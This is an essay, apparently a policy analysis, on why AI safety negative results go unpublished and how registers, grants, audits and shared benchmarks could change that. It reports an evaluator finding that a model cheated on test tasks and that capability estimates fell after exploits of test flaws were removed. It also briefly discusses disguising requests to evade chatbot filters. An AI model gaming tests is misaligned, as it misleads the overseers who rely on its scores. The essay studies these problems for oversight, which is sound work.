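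Company lawyers worry that a published failure could show a court that the company knew about a danger. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Withholding a failure can cost a company more in the end. The forum post recounts how General Motors knew of an ignition fault that could shut off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags, but recalled the cars only about ten years later. The company paid $625 million for 399 claims, 124 of them for deaths, and forfeited another $900 million to the US government. Those cars were on the road, however, and a safety filter that failed in the laboratory and never reached a customer creates little legal risk.

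Lack of time is probably the most common reason for withholding results. A senior Anthropic researcher told the forum post's author that teams weigh the usefulness of a result against the effort of publishing it. That is a sensible reason not to write a full paper, but a weaker one for publishing nothing, since a page of notes takes an afternoon.

### What is documented and what is only alleged

It is harder to establish whether companies also suppress findings because they are inconvenient, since much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made publication harder. Its sources were seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The changes included a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers. Researchers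 also said that the company had held back work showing Google's models to be weaker, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

ITdaily reports in *Gemini Above All* that DeepMind said it still shares a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. The change of policy is therefore well established, but the claims about particular papers rest on unnamed people. In late March, about a week before the newspaper's report, a DeepMind team published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. The rules evidently allowed some unfavourable findings to be published, though these concerned a research tool and not the company's products.

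The evidence about OpenAI is similarly mixed. Four anonymous sources told Wired that the company had grown reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* quotes a memo from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, saying that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects. OpenAI said that it had only expanded the economics team's scope. None of this concerns safety methods.

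The forum post collects accounts of safety research from people who spoke under their own names. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that the company leaves most of its safety work unpublished. Leo Gao, who works there, said that most research on extreme risks is published. Both can be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing work on everyday risks such as hate speech and self-harm. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance when his research drew attention to extreme risks. Gao acknowledged that he may be better than most at ignoring such pressure.

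The firmest evidence comes from the terms that outside testers have disclosed. METR (2026) opened its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. The published report said that the model cheated on METR's tasks at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. OpenAI therefore approved at least one unfavourable finding, but readers cannot tell whether it removed anything else. METR later said that OpenAI had redacted some findings from another project, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

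The same report says OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026. The researchers say the company punished them for speaking out and for working with outsiders. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, and the public record doesn't show who is right. In a letter that CBS News quotes in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the three warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if the firings were fair, staff who are unsure which conversations could get them fired may share less.

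### Results that could help an attacker

Suppose a tester finds a way to disguise harmful requests so they get past a popular chatbot's filter. If she publishes it immediately, anyone can use it until the company fixes the filter. If she tells nobody, the company won't fix the filter, and someone else may find the same method.

The standard way to handle a weakness in software security is coordinated disclosure. The tester reports the weakness privately, the company confirms it and starts on a fix, and they agree on a date after which the tester publishes. *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results*, an essay from the organisation TAIRC, recommends recording the timetable, who is responsible and how far the fix has got, then publishing an account where possible. A firm date matters a lot because a company that can postpone publication until it feels ready has little reason to hurry.

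The procedure doesn't fit AI models perfectly. The same disguise may work on several companies' models, so the tester may have to warn all of them. And if people have downloaded a model, its developer can't fix their copies, so delaying publication doesn't help much.

Redaction works better there. The tester could report that a filter missed 40% of disguised requests and its baseline missed 38%, without publishing any of the requests. That would give readers the comparison they need to choose between the two. But they would have to trust her figures unless she also shared the requests privately with a few groups able to repeat the test, such as a government institute.

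The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, is one channel companies have set up for restricted sharing. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to use it to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. According to the forum post, the full agreement is not public, and the published part doesn't seem to cover ways of preventing the problems. When a reader asked how many staff the body has and what its workshops have achieved, the post's author conceded that the body needed independent checking before anyone recommended it.

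Some results, such as detailed findings on how a model can help someone make a weapon, stay dangerous however long the publisher waits. In these cases, the publisher should release the conclusion and restrict the method indefinitely. A safety technique that also makes models more capable raises a milder version of the problem. Test organisers need to protect hidden items only until they retire the test, and can report scores, sample sizes and scoring rules in the meantime.

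Another, more speculative worry is that models trained on papers about AI misbehaviour will learn to misbehave. Alex Turner, the safety researcher who named this "self-fulfilling misalignment", proposes filtering such papers out of training data. He doesn't want people to stop sharing their views, and doubts that self-censorship would make a difference when models are trained on trillions of words.

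Few negative results about safety methods raise any of these problems. If a training technique fails on a small research model and no company uses it, an attacker learns nothing useful from the failure. The exceptions are mostly failures of safeguards already in use.

### Careless failures and too many reports

A flawed experiment can lead researchers to abandon a good idea. In the Springer Nature survey, 13% of respondents had cancelled planned work because of somebody else's null result. One American materials scientist recalled publishing evidence that a line of research on removing sulphur from coal rested on false positives, after which work in that area practically stopped. That was a good outcome if the evidence was right, but a weak test could have had the same effect.

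If researchers give up on a method after $n$ independent tests have failed to find an effect, the share of working methods they lose is

$$(1-\text{power})^n$$

Abandoning a method after a single small test is a very poor policy. At 30% power, researchers who drop a method after one failed test discard 70% of the methods that work, and those who wait for three failures discard 34%. At 80% power, the losses are 20% and less than 1%.

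Withholding results doesn't prevent this, however, because a team that misreads its own weak test will drop the idea whether or not it publishes. If it doesn't publish, nobody outside the team can find the mistake. Because AxBench was published, later researchers could choose better-labelled features and show that sparse autoencoders steer models better than AxBench had found. Researchers may also keep treating an idea as untested when few of them have heard that it failed. One physicist in the survey published a null result in a fourth-choice journal and still sees the idea described as "plausible but untested".

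The objection does justify more care before publication. The TAIRC essay proposes that a team rerun the test if a correctable fault could explain the failure, and call the result inconclusive if the evidence can't separate the possible explanations. If a later test overturns the result, the original report should stay up with a note. These rules are sensible, though nobody has yet tried them as a system. A report should also state the smallest effect its test could reliably have detected, so that readers can see how much the failure rules out.

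The other scientific objection is that useful reports would be hard to find among the many poor ones. Experiments on small models are cheap, so there could be a lot of reports. If 500 safety researchers each reported ten failures a year, they would produce 5,000 reports, more than twice the number of safety papers that Silva found at ten conferences.

Researchers would not have to read every published negative result. A researcher with a new idea needs to find the five or six people who tried something close to it. The TAIRC essay proposes a short, searchable card for each result, listing the exact claim, model version, baseline, uncertainty and any other explanation for the failure. She could use those fields to exclude every test with fewer than 400 items or no serious baseline.

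The card wouldn't reveal a mistake its author hadn't noticed. A failure caused by a broken grader looks just like a real one. So there is a case for refusing reports from people who haven't checked their scoring code and baseline. That would reduce the number of reports and add very little work for a careful researcher.

### When withholding is defensible and who should decide

Withholding a sound result is defensible when publishing it would cause a specific harm that removing the dangerous details would not prevent. Unless the danger is permanent, the withholding should last only until a set date or event, such as a repair. Readers should also learn that something is missing and roughly why. Embarrassment is not a good enough reason to withhold a result, and neither is a lack of time, which can justify a shorter report.

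A researcher whose method failed on an open model can decide alone whether to withhold the result. When the result is a weakness in a product, neither the tester nor the company should decide alone. The tester may not know how long a repair takes and gets credit for publishing, while the company could lose customers if the weakness became public.

In its November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors, OpenAI made a partial attempt to share the decision about what to withhold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can ask one of them, Apollo Research, to redact confidential material, but not to redact a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can say how redactions affect its conclusions, and in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it calls its right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. These terms are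 better than letting a company's communications department veto findings.

OpenAI still controls what the assessors see. It can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Apollo can object to redactions, but not to the omission of a study it never heard about.

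The decision about disputed results should therefore go to someone who can see the unedited material and has no stake in the product, such as a government institute or an auditor whom the company can't dismiss. The forum post suggests audits of this kind, in which outsiders bound by confidentiality would see all of a company's safety research. The auditor could then publish how many finished studies the company had withheld and the reason for each, without revealing their contents.

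## What would lead researchers and companies to report negative results

Most failed experiments contain no secrets, but they go unreported because researchers get so little in return for writing them up. Suppose five teams, one after another, each spend three months on the same safety method, which doesn't work. If the first team spends half a month on a report and the other four read it in time, those four save up to twelve months in total. The first team saves nothing and loses half a month it could have spent on its next idea.

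The report can be worth writing even if most people miss it. If each of the other four teams has a probability $q$ of finding the report before it starts and acting on it, the expected saving is $4 \times 3 \times q = 12q$ months. That exceeds the half month spent writing the report once $q$ is above about 4%. Twelve months is the best case, and the saving is at most four months if all five teams start at about the same time and the report appears when the others have a month left.

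A remedy therefore has to make the report much cheaper to write or give the first team a reason to write it.

### When competing researchers gain from disclosure

Competition can reduce the benefit of sharing failures. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2021), in *Negative results in science*, model two researchers who race to publish the same idea without knowing whether it is sound. While they work, either may find decisive evidence against it, such as a counterexample to a theorem, and give up. Whoever publishes first pays the cost of publishing but wins a prize only if the idea is sound. The other gets nothing.

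An invented example shows how the model works. The idea has a 50% chance of being sound, and if it is unsound, each researcher has a 50% chance of discovering that within three months. If both announce their failures, three months without an announcement is evidence from two searches. An unsound idea would survive both searches only 25% of the time, so each researcher's confidence rises to

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.25} = 80\%$$

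If neither announces failures, each has only one search to go on and is 67% confident after three months. Reaching 80% takes six.

Now suppose that publishing costs 80% of what the prize is worth. A researcher who is 80% confident breaks even, but if she waits to be surer, her rival will publish first. Both are ready to publish after three months if failures are announced, but neither publishes before six months if failures are hidden. Their expected gain is zero either way, because they use the information from announced failures to publish sooner rather than to earn more.

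Bobtcheff and her co-authors also found that a planner who is more concerned about false claims than the researchers are may prefer failures to stay private, since that delays publication. Disclosure can become the better policy if the researcher who comes second also gets a large enough reward. They therefore advise policymakers to reduce winner-takes-all competition before regulating disclosure. Karl and colleagues cite the paper in arguing for the publication of negative results in machine learning. It supports them where competition is mild, but it is a reason to oppose compulsory disclosure where competition is severe.

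A revised version, *Information disclosure in preemption races* (2025), considers a race in which only one competitor shares its failures. In the example above, the secretive researcher learns from both searches and is 80% confident after three months, while the open one is only 67% confident and must be more cautious. A company that shares its failures while its rivals hide theirs may therefore fall behind. In the revised model, a moderate reward for disclosure does more good than a large one, because a large reward makes every competitor disclose, and the race between them then eliminates the benefit.

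These results don't undermine the example of the five teams. Both versions of the model assume that learning takes researchers no time or money and that only publishing does. The model therefore leaves out the months each team wastes on a dead end, which are the main thing a report would save. It also treats every failure as decisive, whereas a failed safety experiment may just have been a weak test.

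Some evidence suggests that competitors act on each other's failures. The revised paper cites a 2021 study by Krieger, who found that drug companies were more likely to drop a project after a rival using similar technology dropped out, even though the rival's exit left them with less competition.

AI safety conferences could easily treat two papers with the same finding as equally new if they arrive within six months of each other. Researchers who expect some credit for coming second have less to lose by telling others what failed.

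### Accepting papers before the results exist

A Registered Report is a paper that a journal accepts based on its question and method, before the results exist. The researcher submits her introduction and methods, reviewers ask for changes, and the journal then promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as she follows the plan. She no longer needs a positive result to publish, and a negative result takes less work to write up because she has already written about half of the article.

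*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. The 95% confidence interval for the Registered Reports is about 32% to 55%, so chance can't explain the gap.

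Scheel and her co-authors think a plausible explanation is that Registered Reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both. But researchers weren't randomly assigned to a format. They may choose a Registered Report when they doubt a hypothesis, because it lets them publish even if the hypothesis fails. Many early Registered Reports also repeated older studies, sometimes because people already suspected the original finding was wrong. Either would lower the share of positive results without any change in honesty.

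Those explanations could account for some of the gap, but they don't make 96% believable. If a share $h$ of hypotheses are true, a study's power is $w$ and 5% of false hypotheses pass by luck, the share of positive results should be

$$hw + 0.05(1-h)$$

Even if every hypothesis were true, a 96% share of positive results would require 96% power. Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that this share is inconsistent with the much lower power that psychology studies usually have. With 50% power and only true hypotheses, half of the results would be positive. The figure for Registered Reports is easier to explain, since at 90% power it would mean about 46% of the hypotheses were true.

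The promise to publish may matter more than the advance plan, because a researcher who preregisters without that promise can still leave a disappointing study unpublished. Schäfer and Schwarz reported in 2019 that 64% of results were positive in preregistered psychology papers, some of which were Registered Reports, compared with 79% in other papers. That gap is much smaller than the one Scheel found, although the samples differ. Other comparisons of ordinary preregistration have given mixed results.

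Registered Reports also have loopholes. A researcher can withdraw the paper after seeing the results, so journals should publish a list of accepted plans and what happened to each. She can also run the experiment before submitting the plan. This is difficult when the experiment needs hundreds of volunteers, but easy with a small language model, which she can retrain in an afternoon without anyone knowing.

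In AI safety, registered reports make most sense for large experiments, such as testing a training method on hundreds of processors for a month. Reviewers can improve the design before anyone spends the money, and few teams could afford to run the experiment secretly beforehand. Registered reports make little sense for a two-day experiment that would have to wait three months for reviewers.

### What registration changed in clinical trials

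Medicine has gone further and made registration compulsory. Under a US law passed in 2007, the people responsible for most drug and device trials after the earliest phase must register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must name the main outcome and post the results, usually within a year of collecting the last data on that outcome, even if no journal will publish them.

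Many trials miss the deadline. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. About 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The Food and Drug Administration could fine sponsors who failed to report more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone by then. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021.

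Even with weak enforcement, the register let DeVito and his co-authors name the trials that had not reported results, and their group runs a website that lists such trials. Nobody can draw up a similar list for AI safety experiments, because there is no record of which ones took place.

Registration may also have changed what the published trials found. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published later had been registered, and only two (8%) found such a benefit.

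Other things also changed over those decades, such as improvements in ordinary care that left less room for a new drug to help. But a detail of the later trials suggests that registration was part of the cause. In 12 of the 25, the treatment showed a significant benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, nearly half of the trials could have looked like successes. Several published articles on the antidepressant trials had hidden failures this way.

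The law works as well as it does because a drug company can't sell a drug without the regulator's approval and can't test one without patients and hospitals. A safety researcher needs only a computer, so a law requiring her to register every experiment would be almost impossible to enforce. A rule is more practical when she needs something from someone else, such as a grant, a place at a conference or a score on a hidden test.

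### What machine learning has tried

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams say such efforts drew few submissions compared with the main conferences, and wrote in 2025 that AI venues still did not require preregistration. Karl and colleagues think preregistration was not widely adopted partly because machine learning moves fast and researchers want to change direction during a project. Researchers in other fields have reported that preregistration made their projects longer and more stressful, but they still recommended it.

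*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* contains the most direct proposal for a register in AI safety and a good case against it. Its author worried that poor work would make the reports useless and that checking them would take up the best reviewers' time. If researchers left dangerous experiments out, the gaps might show a newcomer where to look. If they registered such experiments, they might feel obliged to publish the results. Many researchers would also have to join before the register was useful to anyone.

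The author concluded that a register "doesn't seem like a very good idea" because of the costs and the low chance of success. That seems right for a register of every experiment, but the objections are much weaker for one limited to a single kind of claim, such as a claim to beat the standard method on a particular benchmark. Reviewers would have less to check, and organisers could leave out dangerous topics.

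Several workshops and journals already invite negative results. Karl and colleagues list the "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshop, held at NeurIPS until at least 2023, and the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (language technology). A journal for negative results in that field had seen little activity in recent years. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal founded in 2022, asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some readers would be interested. It does not require a new method to beat the best existing one, so a careful study with a negative result can meet its criteria.

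The inactive journal suggests that a place to publish is not enough, and most of the null results in Franco's study were never submitted to a journal. Researchers might submit more of these results to a specialist venue if they expected a fair hearing, but they would still have to write the papers, and a hiring committee might value those papers less than ones about successes. Lee favours publishing failures but accepts that the pressure on researchers will stay the same until the people who hire and promote them count failures as an achievement.

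A venue also has to decide which failures to accept. Lee sorts them by cause. A sound experiment that finds no effect is almost always worth publishing. A failure caused by a bad method is worth publishing only if the mistake is common enough for a warning to help others. When nobody can tell whether the idea or the experiment was at fault, a venue could accept a short note if it labelled it inconclusive.

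### Grants, prizes and reports written by AI

A funder is in a better position than a journal to get negative results reported, because it knows which projects it paid for and can hold back the last part of a grant until the researcher reports what happened. The UK's Health Technology Assessment programme does this and publishes the final reports in its own journal, whatever they find. Researchers connected with the programme reported in *BMJ Open* in 2013 that nearly all of its recent projects had led to a publication. The method suits the problem of unreported results, but small AI safety grants might not do as well, because the programme mostly pays for large studies with professional staff.

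The same rule could work for AI safety grants without requiring a full paper. The researcher would submit two pages giving the claim, baseline, model, number of test items and result, and the funder would post them. She could evade the rule by describing the project so vaguely that no outcome would count as a failure. The funder could prevent this by copying the main claim from her application and asking her to report whether her results supported it.

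The forum proposal for a register suggests small grants for writing up negative results as a cheaper option. If a researcher costs $15,000 a month, a grant covering half a month costs $7,500, and 20 such grants cost $150,000. The funder breaks even if the 20 reports together prevent ten months of repeated work. No funder seems to have tested whether they would. A funder could offer the grants to a random half of the researchers whose projects had failed, then compare how many from each half published.

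Prizes attract attention to failures that many people would want to know about. A NeurIPS workshop on the science of deep learning, for example, ran a "debunking challenge" for work that tested common beliefs in the field. But the easiest way to make a popular method fail is to implement it badly, so judges should ask the method's inventors to check the set-up before anybody sees the result. Judges are also likely to favour surprising failures, so a prize would do little for a researcher whose obscure idea didn't work.

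Language models could reduce the time it takes to write a report. A researcher usually has her code, settings and scores on her computer already, and a model could draft a two-page note from them in minutes. If she needs one working day to check the draft, the report takes about a twentieth of a month instead of half a month. In the example of the five teams, the report would then be worthwhile if each of the other teams had just a 0.4% chance of acting on it.

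Reports that take little effort to write could also overwhelm the people who check them. Lee notes that submissions to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, rose from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026. Pangram Labs, a company that detects AI-written text, flagged 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference as entirely AI-generated. A model that writes up a failed experiment may also miss the bug that caused the failure and present the result as certain. The researcher should therefore have to rerun the baseline and confirm that it gives the expected score.

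### Whether outside evaluators may publish bad news

Companies run many of the most informative safety tests, and grant conditions or workshops that welcome negative results won't influence them much. Outside evaluators can report results a company would prefer to leave out, but only if their contracts allow it.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) says that an evaluator's report should state the claim being tested, the exact system, the computing budget, the methods used to get the best performance out of the model, and the checks for errors. All of this is subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns". The guidance does not address whether an evaluator may publish an unfavourable finding if the company objects.

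Parts of the guidance would still make negative results more reliable. When a model fails to do something dangerous, the tester may not have tried hard enough. In one test of hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the model's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. A report that gave only the first score could have led readers to believe that the model lacked an ability it had. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to describe such a result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

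The guidance also asks evaluators to look for cheating. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after staff excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the test. OpenAI cites this correction approvingly, although it makes the model look less capable. But a company can approve of some unflattering findings and still have the power to block others.

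Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that evaluators with access to private information usually work under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence what evaluators test, when they test it and what they publish. They propose public disclosure of financial ties and standard contracts, so that a company can't look for the auditor with the most convenient terms. Under their proposal, the company could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would see the full version.

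A full report is valuable even if the public never reads it, because a director or regulator who has seen a serious finding can't later claim ignorance. Payment is a harder problem, because an auditor chosen and paid by the company may soften a finding to keep the client, even if nobody asks it to. Brundage and colleagues want a public body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, and they call for research into other ways of paying auditors. Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research or other groups that evaluate AI companies, so they know these contracts first-hand but would also benefit from a larger market for audits.

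A good contract could give the company a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to correct errors and request redactions on security grounds. The evaluator would then be free to publish and would list the number of redactions and the reason for each. A company could still avoid these terms by never commissioning the test. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that governments require audits of companies that want to sell them AI systems. They also propose legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith, which would help people who have no contract.

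Public ratings put some pressure on companies to report negative results. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI companies in July, using criteria that include outside testing before release and independent review of companies' own safety evaluations. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. Four of the nine companies did not return the survey. Companies may dismiss the grades because the institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI. The index also grades companies on their benchmark scores and safety incidents, so a company that publishes a bad result could gain marks for openness and lose them for safety. Grading disclosure separately, regardless of the results, would give companies a clearer incentive to publish.

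Some companies also fear that sharing results with competitors could break competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this fear can discourage cooperation even if it has no good legal basis. Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law permits. Felstead proposes official guidance or a legal exemption for safety work. Either would help companies exchange private reports on failed methods, but wouldn't give them a reason to do so. A company that publishes a failure has much less to fear from competition law than one that agrees with a rival about what to do next.

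### What the law requires companies to report

No current AI law works like the register of clinical trials, but some laws require companies to disclose results. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers must also include the evaluation results in their technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can request. Those who sign the EU's code of practice also agree to send the office a report on each model, with its evaluation results and any available reports by outside evaluators. The public may see only a summary.

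California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires more public disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer may remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

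These laws require the companies they cover to report the assessments they carry out under their own safety policies, including any failed tests. But companies have a lot of freedom in writing those policies. If a company calls a worrying experiment exploratory research, outsiders may never learn that it took place.

The laws also concern the safety of models rather than the success of safety methods. Suppose a company tries five ways of training a model to resist jailbreaks, four fail, and it releases a model trained with the fifth. It may have to report how well the finished model resists misuse, but neither law requires it to publish the four failures, which would be the most useful results for another developer choosing a training method.

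A law could require reports of negative results, but it would have to define a "method" and an "attempt", and companies would have good reason to define both terms narrowly. It would be simpler to start with tests that companies want to enter.

### A shared benchmark with declared entries

Researchers want an official score on a shared benchmark's hidden test. The organiser controls that score, so it can require disclosure as a condition of taking part.

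A team would first declare its entry on a public page, stating its method, model, baseline and main score, and the smallest improvement worth having. It would then send the organiser two versions of the model, one trained with the method and one with the baseline. The organiser would run both on the hidden test and publish the scores on a date fixed in advance. The team could comment on the result but not remove it.

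Readers would see a page like this invented example. The test has 4,000 harmful requests, and all the teams had agreed that an improvement of less than 3 percentage points would not be worthwhile.

| Entry | Harmful answers, baseline | Harmful answers, new method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 10.0% | 6.1% | Better than the baseline |
| Filter B | 10.0% | 9.8% | No worthwhile difference |
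| Training method C | – | – | Withdrawn before scoring, because the team ran out of computing time |
| Training method D | 12.4% | 12.9%, then 9.0% | Better than the baseline after the organiser fixed a scoring fault; both scores shown |

Filter B's inventors would have filled in a form before they knew the result, and the organiser would have done the rest, so they would never have had to decide whether their failure was worth half a month of writing. The organiser would produce the scores itself, so unlike the Food and Drug Administration, it wouldn't need to chase anybody for missing results.

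A full list of entries would also help readers judge the successes. Suppose an entry beats its baseline by 2.5 standard errors. A useless method would do that well only about 0.6% of the time, so the result looks convincing. But if the list shows 40 entries, there is about a 22% chance that at least one of 40 useless methods would do that well, and a careful reader would ask for a second test. When a leaderboard lets developers test variants privately, as Chatbot Arena has, readers can't make this calculation.

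Teams would look for ways around the rules. One team could enter many near-identical methods under different names, so the organiser should register organisations, limit how often each can enter and group related entries. A team could also test several versions on practice prompts and enter only the best. That would hide some failures, but the published score would still be fair because the team would not have seen the test items. The organiser could ask teams to state in the declaration how many versions they had tried. Some would lie, but their statements would be public, so former colleagues could contradict them.

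Companies could also refuse to take part. If only some developers disclose their failures, those that don't may gain an advantage, as the revised model of competing researchers predicts. Journals and conferences could reduce that advantage by refusing to print claims about the benchmark without an entry number, as leading medical journals refuse unregistered trials. Government buyers could ask for the number as well. The benchmark could also credit teams that independently confirm a result by listing their names and findings beside the original.

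Companies will be more willing to enter if the rules protect real secrets. An entry could start as a one-line description, with details added a year later. The organiser could withhold the text of a dangerous answer but still count it in the score. Entries that involve weapons or unfixed weaknesses in products could go to a government institute instead.

A first round could be small. Ten laboratories could each enter three methods for reducing jailbreaks in the same open model, and the organiser would publish all 30 results. Researchers would then have the first direct count of how often such methods fail to beat their baselines, which they could compare with the share of failures reported in ordinary papers on jailbreaks.
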